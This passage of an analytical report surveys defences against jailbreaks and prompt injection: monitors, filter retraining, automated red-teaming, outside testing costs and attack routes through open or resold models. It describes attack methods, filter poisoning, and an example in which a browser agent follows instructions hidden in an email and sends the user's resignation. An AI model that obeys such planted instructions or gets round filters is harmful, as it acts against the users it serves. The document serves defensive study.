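Piet and colleagues tested a sudden change in attacks by generating prompts with GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks absent from their data. The retrained filter caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew a harmful reply from a model.

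### Finding jailbreaks by their effects

The same researchers designed a second method, active monitoring, to detect jailbreaks unlike any in the training data. It relies on universal jailbreaks working with many different requests. When a prompt draws a harmful reply, a language model separates the harmful request from the text around it. The system then puts ten other harmful requests, each involving a different type of harm, into that text and sends the resulting prompts to a small chat model. If the replies cover at least five types of harm, the system flags the original prompt as a jailbreak.

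The variety of requests matters because some prompts produce only one type of harm. A long violent story may lead the model to continue the story whatever request the system inserts. All ten replies are then violent, and because they count as one type of harm, the system correctly concludes that the prompt is not a universal jailbreak.

Active monitoring caught 79% of the GCG prompts that drew harmful replies and 51% of the AutoDAN ones, several times as many as the retrained filter caught. On the main collection it did worse than the filter, missing 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. But the two methods make different mistakes. Just over half of the jailbreaks the filter missed drew a harmful reply, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those.

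Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to point analysts to possible new jailbreaks rather than to retrain the filter automatically, because a false positive rate of 1% would produce too many false alarms. Active monitoring also depends on another classifier to recognise harmful replies, so it can find a new disguise for a known harm but would miss a kind of harm that the classifier does not recognise.

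Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for unfamiliarity instead of harmful effects. Their monitor compares the guarded model's internal activations on recent prompts with stored examples of each known attack method. For a prompt $x$ and a known method $k$, it computes

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + m_k(x)}{n_k + 1}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of stored examples of the method, and $m_k(x)$ is the number of them that lie at least as far from the method's average as $x$ does. If there are 99 examples and none lies that far out, $p_k(x)$ is 0.01, so the prompt is very unusual for that method. The monitor then combines the last ten prompts:

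$$C = \min_k \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=1}^{10} -\log p_k(x_r)$$

A prompt with $p_k = 0.01$ adds about 4.6 to the sum, and one with $p_k = 0.5$ adds only 0.7. Because of the minimum, $C$ is high only if none of the known methods explains the recent prompts. The monitor raises an alarm when $C$ stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

The researchers tested this on eleven attack methods, treating one at a time as unknown. The monitor detected 46% of switches to an unknown method, and a version that accumulates evidence from the whole history detected 65%. Neither gave a false alarm on the 1,835 test streams that came from a single known method. When the monitors were added to two existing filters, the system blocked 7 to 10 percentage points more of the otherwise successful attacks.

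The monitors mostly missed attack methods that resembled a known one. These misses matter less because a filter is more likely to catch such attacks itself. A bigger limitation is that the test streams contained only attacks. Real traffic is mostly harmless, so an operator would first have to pick out the attacks.

### Patching from a few examples

An operator may have only one or two examples of a new jailbreak when someone first notices it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) showed that this can be enough to block similar jailbreaks. They gave a language model one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had it write about 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained the filter on these imitations and on harmless queries.

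The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for strategies the filter had trained on and more than 15 for altered versions of them. For one strategy, the filter trained on requests written in a Caesar cipher or as numerical character codes, and the altered version used Morse code. Across both tests, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% of the time when it also trained on imitations of them.

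These results show that a filter can learn to recognize a whole family of attacks from one example, but they don't show that it can recognize a family it has never seen. Patching also begins only after an attack has succeeded and the operator has discovered it. Peng and colleagues therefore consider patching best suited to cases where a single successful attack does little damage.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, report that Anthropic has adopted this approach in its safeguards for dangerous capabilities. They also identify a weakness in training the filter on material derived from attackers' prompts. In their experiments, corrupting about 1% of the training data was enough to make a filter block many harmless queries or miss many harmful ones.

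*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that read a model's internal signals, and found that changing the reference examples to improve detection of one attack family could worsen detection of others. A threshold that made one detector flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts also made it flag between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model it was guarding. An operator who retrains a filter therefore needs to recheck it on old attacks and on current harmless traffic.

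### A commercial filter that updates itself

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has retrained a commercial filter since April 2026. The filter belongs to Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen. Two of the researchers work there and the first author was an intern, so the company has an interest in the results. The team has released its test sets, so others can check some of the claims.

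The system deals with two kinds of new threat. The first is a familiar harmful request in an unfamiliar disguise, such as classical Chinese or a set of equations. The second is an undisguised request involving a kind of harm that the filter never trained on. For example, a bank using the filter noticed that it was letting through requests for help with gambling.

Sangfor's security staff find new disguises through customers' reports, their own red-teaming, research papers and online forums. For new kinds of harm, they also have an automatic signal that picks out conversations unlike anything in the training data and alerts them once at least 30 similar ones have accumulated. This suits common problems such as gambling but would be a poor way to discover a rare and very dangerous request.

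After the staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples, the system runs mostly by itself:

1. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new disguise, they apply it to both harmful and harmless requests. For a new harm, the harmless examples cover the same subject, such as how a bank can detect illegal payments.
2. The system checks the examples and runs the current filter on each one eight times. It keeps every example that the filter ever got wrong or was unsure about, but only some of the easy ones.
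3. It trains a new filter on the examples kept from this and all earlier rounds.
4. It releases the new filter if the F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 out of 100 and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points. Otherwise, it trains the filter further or generates new data.

The table shows F1 scores for six threats as the filter went through six updates. Bold marks the first version trained on each threat.

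| Threat | New in | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | form | 72.7 | **96.7** | 96.1 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | content | 21.6 | 24.6 | **99.0** | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | content | 61.0 | 71.3 | 70.0 | **99.2** | 99.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | content | 52.4 | 58.1 | 55.5 | 60.0 | **98.6** | 99.0 | 98.2 |
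| Role play | form | 84.1 | 86.8 | 84.8 | 87.1 | 87.3 | **98.4** | 97.9 |
| Mathematical symbols | form | 58.0 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 68.7 | **97.0** |

The filter's score on each threat jumped when it trained on that threat and then stayed high. Before that, updates for other threats helped little, raising no score by more than about 11 points. For instance, training on classical Chinese did not improve its score on requests disguised as mathematics.

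Some of the low scores are below what a filter would get by blocking every prompt. The mathematical test has 413 harmful prompts and 497 harmless ones, so blocking everything would score 62. The first six versions of the filter scored between 57 and 69. On gambling, blocking everything would score 64, which is higher than any of the four versions that came before the filter was trained on it. The starting scores are low partly because the researchers built the tests largely from prompts that the filter had misjudged in use.

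An F1 score also does not show which kind of mistake a filter makes. On gambling, the original filter caught only 43% of harmful prompts and blocked 18% of harmless ones. On role play, it caught 97% of harmful prompts but blocked 67% of harmless ones, apparently because it treated role play itself as suspicious. Training corrected both problems and reduced wrongful blocks to below 2% in each case.

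To check whether the filter had learned the disguises in general or only Sangfor's examples of them, Ming and colleagues also tested it on attacks of the same three kinds published by other research teams. These tests contain only harmful prompts, so the share caught can be calculated from the F1 score. The filter caught about 63% of the mathematically disguised attacks just before the relevant update and 86% after it. The final filter caught about 89% of the published attacks in classical Chinese and 94% of those using role play. Training on a disguise protected well against other teams' versions of it, but less completely than the scores in the table suggest.

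### How quickly the operator can respond

A typical update took about 16 hours. Staff spent two hours confirming the threat and preparing examples, and the system took five hours to generate data, three to check it and six to train the filter. Two of the six updates needed extra training and took 24 hours. Sangfor's staff had previously needed 40 to 90 hours to do the same work by hand, and could handle three or four new threats a month.

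Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data because the models that wrote its examples were weak in that language, so staff took over. The system covers only single requests and single exchanges, so it cannot yet handle attacks that unfold over a long conversation.

The response times don't include the period before anyone noticed the threat, which may be much longer than a day. They also don't show how long each fix lasted against people trying to get around it. The later versions kept their high scores on the same tests, but a determined attacker would change the disguise.

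Waiting for a person to confirm each threat slows the system down, but Ming and colleagues keep this step partly to make it harder for attackers to corrupt the training data. Relying on automatic detection can also leave attacks unnoticed. *AdaptiveGuard*, an earlier system, flags unfamiliar prompts and retrains itself on them. In its developers' own tests (*AdaptiveGuard*, 2025), it learned ten attacks in sequence and then blocked all of them. When Sangfor's team tested it, however, it never reacted to dangerous safety advice or false claims about territory, because those prompts looked like ordinary traffic.

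### Describing a new harm in words

An operator may be able to cover new kinds of harm without retraining a filter. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents openly released filters that take a written policy as input with each message they classify. To cover gambling, for example, the operator adds a paragraph explaining what to block and what to allow. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally and says it can change policies faster than it could retrain a classifier.

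However, the filter has to reason through the policy for each message, which takes time and computing power, so OpenAI first uses smaller classifiers to select which messages it should check. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate.

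OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger filter was 46.3% accurate on a test with several policies at once, and that the internal tool was 52.2% accurate. The test is strict, since an answer counts only if it is correct under every policy. Still, an operator who writes a new rule can't assume that the filter will apply it reliably.

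### New disguises and new kinds of harm

Claim (a), that training protects much less against new attack families, holds much more strongly for some disguises than for others. The filter of Piet and colleagues performed well on gradual changes but poorly on automated attacks unlike its training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) left one type of jailbreak out of training at a time and found the same pattern. The more a type differed from the others, the less likely the classifier was to detect it.

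Filters also differ in how much their scores drop on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared scores on 1,300 prompts from public sources with scores on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Some of Qwen3Guard's drop may have occurred because it was trained on the public prompts, which would have inflated its score on them.

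Sangfor's filter gained less from training on other threats than DARWIN's did, perhaps because each of its updates concentrated on a single threat, while DARWIN's filter trained on up to 200 varied disguises. The size of the filter may matter too. Ming and colleagues repeated their experiment with a model from the same series that was almost five times as large. Before training on any of the six threats, the larger model scored 88 on classical Chinese and 70 on mathematical symbols, while the smaller model scored 73 and 58. The larger model scored slightly lower than the smaller one on the three new kinds of harm.

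That difference makes sense because a more capable model may see through an unfamiliar disguise, but it cannot apply an operator's ban on gambling advice unless someone supplies that rule. Two other models of 2 to 3 billion parameters did as well as the large one on classical Chinese, so size is not the whole explanation.

Claim (a) holds strongly for new kinds of harm in Sangfor's data, but for a reason that has little to do with the malware arms race. The filter let through requests for betting tips because its developer had not yet trained it to block them, not because users had designed a way around it. Better attack generators would not have solved this, since they disguise requests that the developer already counts as harmful.

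Claim (c), that the contest continues after release, also fits the evidence. Sangfor faced 15 new threats in about two months. Unlike the simulated spammer and spam filter, which kept returning to old tactics, Sangfor's filter retained what it had learned, so each update added to its protection. But only some of those updates responded to attackers. Others met a customer's needs or local content rules, and an operator would have to make such changes even if nobody wrote another jailbreak.

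Training against generated attacks before release is unlikely to remove the need for these updates. Nobody has yet published a long test of this for filters, but *REPLICANT* (2026) reports one for malware. Adversarial training cut the success rate of generated attacks to near zero but raised the detector's F1 score on later files only from 26.7 to 29.5. Retraining on newly labelled files raised that score to 49.8, but generated attacks still succeeded at least 88% of the time. Combining the two also improved detection of later files, but about 20% of generated attacks then succeeded.

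## What operators can do when a new attack appears

Sangfor's records show that retraining a filter can take less than a day once somebody has noticed a new attack. An operator that runs the filter on its own servers can also act before the new version is ready, because attackers have to send their attempts to those servers. The operator can log the attempts, group them by account and suspend the attacker's account. Later, it can update the filter for everyone at once.

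### From first attempt to fix

The table compares such a filter with an antivirus product that runs on customers' computers.

| Stage | Antivirus on customers' computers | Filter on the operator's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | The attacker tests a copy in private until a version passes | The attacker sends attempts to the operator or practises on a substitute |
| Records | The maker sees only what customers' computers report | The operator can log every exchange |
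| Source | A file rarely identifies its author | Every exchange belongs to an account |
| First response | The maker can block the file and exact copies of it | The operator can suspend or restrict the account |
| Fix | Every computer has to receive the update | The next message from any user goes through the new filter |
| Next attack | The attacker tests the update in private | The attacker has to send new attempts |

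An operator that hosts its detector can update it for all users at once, and an antivirus maker can do this in part. Microsoft runs part of its Defender antivirus in the cloud, and Google could replace Gmail's file-type model for all users at once. Cylance's detector ran on customers' machines, but the company still sent out a fix automatically within three days.

When an attack gets past the filter, the log records it but doesn't flag it, so the operator doesn't know it is there. The failed attempts that came before it are easier to find. When the red team of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked one chatbot, it used software to send thousands of questions, The Star reports, which an ordinary customer would rarely do. OpenAI also lists "offline detection" among its safeguards, alongside the model's refusals and the filters that act during a conversation. A check that runs afterwards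 can be slower and more thorough because no user is waiting for the answer.

Noticing an attack sooner can help an operator more than fixing it faster. Suppose people use a new jailbreak ten times an hour, nobody notices for ten days, and the fix then takes 16 hours. The jailbreak works 2,560 times. Halving the time for the fix would prevent 80 of those uses, while halving the time before anyone notices would prevent 1,200.

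### What an account adds

Flagging accounts also helps with the base-rate problem. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 10 million exchanges a day are attacks. A filter that catches 99% of attacks but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless exchanges would block about 100,000 harmless exchanges to catch 990 attacks, so only about 1% of its blocks would be correct. Suppose the operator has flagged a small group of accounts that send 10,000 exchanges a day, including all 1,000 attacks. The same filter, applied only to those accounts, would still catch 990 attacks but block only 90 harmless exchanges, so about 92% of its blocks would be correct.

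The example shows why an operator might treat some users more strictly than others, although not all real attackers use accounts that the operator has already flagged. OpenAI, for instance, trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released after GPT-5.6, to be able to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, including requests with both harmless and harmful uses. This is milder than suspension and does less damage to an honest customer who is flagged by mistake.

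Linking exchanges can also help against the mosaic prompt, which splits a harmful task into harmless questions asked in separate conversations. OpenAI reports that, for Astra, it improved how its safeguards use context from other conversations. But an attacker can respond by spreading the questions over several accounts.

### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

An operator can shorten the delay further by finding an attack before anyone uses it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attempt to do this for Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. In December 2025, OpenAI released a security update because its automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injection.

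The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. It drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and may repeat the process several times before finalizing it. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker gets more information from each failure than an outside attacker would.

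In OpenAI's example, the attacker puts a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent reads the email, follows the instructions hidden in it and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

After such a discovery, OpenAI trains an updated agent, focusing on attacks that still succeed. It had already released one model trained this way to all Atlas users. It also uses the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model, and says it can apply the same process to attacks seen in real use.

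Like the later GPT-Red, the loop hardens the model rather than a separate filter. Still, it shows that an operator can find a new class of attack, train against it and ship a fix. OpenAI reports that its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. But the announcement does not include attack success rates for the old and new models, so outsiders cannot judge how much the update helped.

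Hosting also gives less protection against prompt injection than against jailbreaks, because the account belongs to the victim. The attacker may be a stranger who sent an email or edited a web page. OpenAI can update the agent for everyone, but it has no attacker's account to suspend.

OpenAI expects prompt injection, like online scams, to be "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view that month, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be 'solved' for browser agents*, and advised organisations to limit the damage an attack can do. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher, argues in Nolan's (2025) *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that red-teaming can catch obvious failures without changing the underlying problem. He thinks changing that problem requires clearer limits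 on what an agent may do and whose instructions it should follow.

Atlas has some limits of this kind. Users can run the agent without logging in to their accounts, and the agent is designed to ask before it sends an email or completes a purchase. These limits don't depend on recognising the disguise, so they can work against attacks that nobody has seen, although asking first only helps if the user reads the request before approving it.

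### How long safeguards last against outside testers

UK AISI has tested safeguards repeatedly since 2024. In May of that year, it found leading chatbots highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. The 40-fold increase in the time its experts needed came later and applies only to certain kinds of malicious request, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Protection also varied between companies, and Davies put the time for different developers' latest models at anywhere from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

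The results from 2026 mostly concern cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. The testers developed some of them within hours, according to a summary of the card by the security website Penligent. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and countered them before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

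Neither "within hours" nor the six hours that UK AISI needed for OpenAI's newest chatbot in May 2026 is longer than the seven hours Davies gave for the stronger model in the earlier comparison. So the times have not kept rising as they did between those two earlier models. Safeguards may still have improved, because the testers' tools improved too, and the earlier figures may come from biology, where companies had invested most.

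We also can't infer from UK AISI's times how long an ordinary attacker would need, because its testers had help that an outsider would not have. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company gave them prototypes of its filters, its internal rules on biological misuse and access to the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some safeguards and some enforcement against accounts so that the testers could study one part of the system at a time.

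FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, estimates how much money, rather than time, an attacker would need to find a universal jailbreak. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and assumed the attacker had the same tools as they did.

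| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; probably more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, although UK AISI had found them for GPT-5.6 in every round. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had countered UK AISI's attacks by the time it released the model, and FAR.AI assumed an attacker who puts in little effort and combines familiar tricks. FAR.AI adds that an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks on some models. Even $14,000 is not much for a criminal group, so the two strong results rule out little more than cheap attacks of this kind.

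Being able to respond quickly helps only if operators do respond, and the weak results suggest that some don't. FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defended against, so the operators of the weaker models could have fixed these problems without waiting for a new idea. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that attacks by people with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

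### What bounties and system cards disclose

Anthropic's bounties remain the most detailed public record, because the company published the number of attempts and the estimated hours as well as the number of successes. The AI Security Institute reports that its red-teaming exercise with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, but that total is hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the strength of each defence.

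Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is more useful for comparing models. The company takes attacks for its tests from the 19 public contests it has held, and it keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. In November 2026 it estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures come from an outside tester, but they measure one attempt, not a long search by a determined attacker.

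Most figures in system cards come from the operator itself. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's collection of cyber jailbreaks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as many. OpenAI chose and graded these tests, and they measure the model's refusals rather than the filters around it.

The company also retests each new model on jailbreaks from earlier periods, which is useful because resistance can decline from one model to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of a later system card, notes that OpenAI found both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects. OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, which Mowshowitz considers a partial remedy.

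Replacing the model can undo earlier progress even if attackers do nothing new. Operators can keep a separate filter that reads only text when they change the model behind it, but they can't simply reuse a probe like Anthropic's, because its weights depend on one particular model's internal activations.

More jailbreaks are reported than staff can fix at once, so an operator also has to decide which to fix first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks, which Ferreira (2026) describes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

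### Models that anyone can download

None of these responses is available for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can run the model on their own computers without the filter. The developer cannot see attempted attacks, close accounts or withdraw copies that people already have. Only the refusals trained into the model remain, and users can test those in private for as long as they need, much as malware authors test their code against antivirus products.

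Some attackers already take this route. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said in November 2026 that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. He said that older open models such as DeepSeek's were good enough for many of these groups, and that the models' safeguards were easy to overcome (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). An attacker whose request is refused can start a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent given only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

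A better filter on a hosted model would not have prevented such an attack if the attacker was using an open model. FAR.AI similarly argues that people refused by one hosted model will probably try others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest capable model they can reach. A strong filter is therefore most useful when it restricts access to abilities that weaker or open models lack.

### Resold accounts

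The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026, and attributed their speed and low cost to attack software combined with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorized access to a hosted model's API, the connection through which other programs use the model. The model's operator still sees every attempt made this way, but an account no longer reliably identifies one person, and a suspended attacker can buy access through another account.

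Suppose the operator closes an account after five blocked attempts, and each attempt independently succeeds at the 1.4% rate in Gray Swan's figures. An attacker with one account has about a 7% chance of succeeding before losing it. The chance rises to 51% with ten accounts and 97% with fifty. At Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 5.7%, ten accounts would give a 95% chance.

Operators can look for other links between accounts, such as similar prompts or payment details, and change the filter after the first few accounts fail. Updating the filter is more dependable than suspending accounts because it affects every account, including resold ones. Neither the NCSC nor Johnson gives the share of attacks that relied on resellers, so the size of this gap is unknown.

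*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's view that none of the weaknesses being exploited were novel. An organisation that has fixed known flaws is therefore protected from most of these attacks even if every filter fails. The agency also noted that fast, large-scale attacks leave many traces for the victim's security staff to find.

### When one answer is enough

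All these responses require the operator to tolerate a few successful attacks while it learns about them. This is reasonable for spam or gambling tips, but much less so if a single reply could give somebody the missing step in making a weapon, because that person still has the reply after the operator closes the account and retrains the filter.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, disputes that one answer is usually enough for an attacker. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that its safeguards put barriers at steps all along the path to severe harm. This argument is stronger when the operator hosts the model, because each further request gives the operator another chance to notice the attack. If the operator has a 20% chance of detecting each request, independently of the others, it has an 89% chance of detecting an attacker who needs ten requests, but only a 20% chance of detecting one who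 needs a single request.

The chances of catching each step of an attack may not be independent, because a disguise that hides the first step from the safeguards may also hide the next nine. A universal jailbreak can work across many steps, and those that UK AISI found for GPT-5.6 kept working during long tasks in which the model looked for software flaws and wrote code to exploit them. An agent can also finish every step before staff can read an alert, so for such tasks the operator needs safeguards that can automatically stop the model while it is working.
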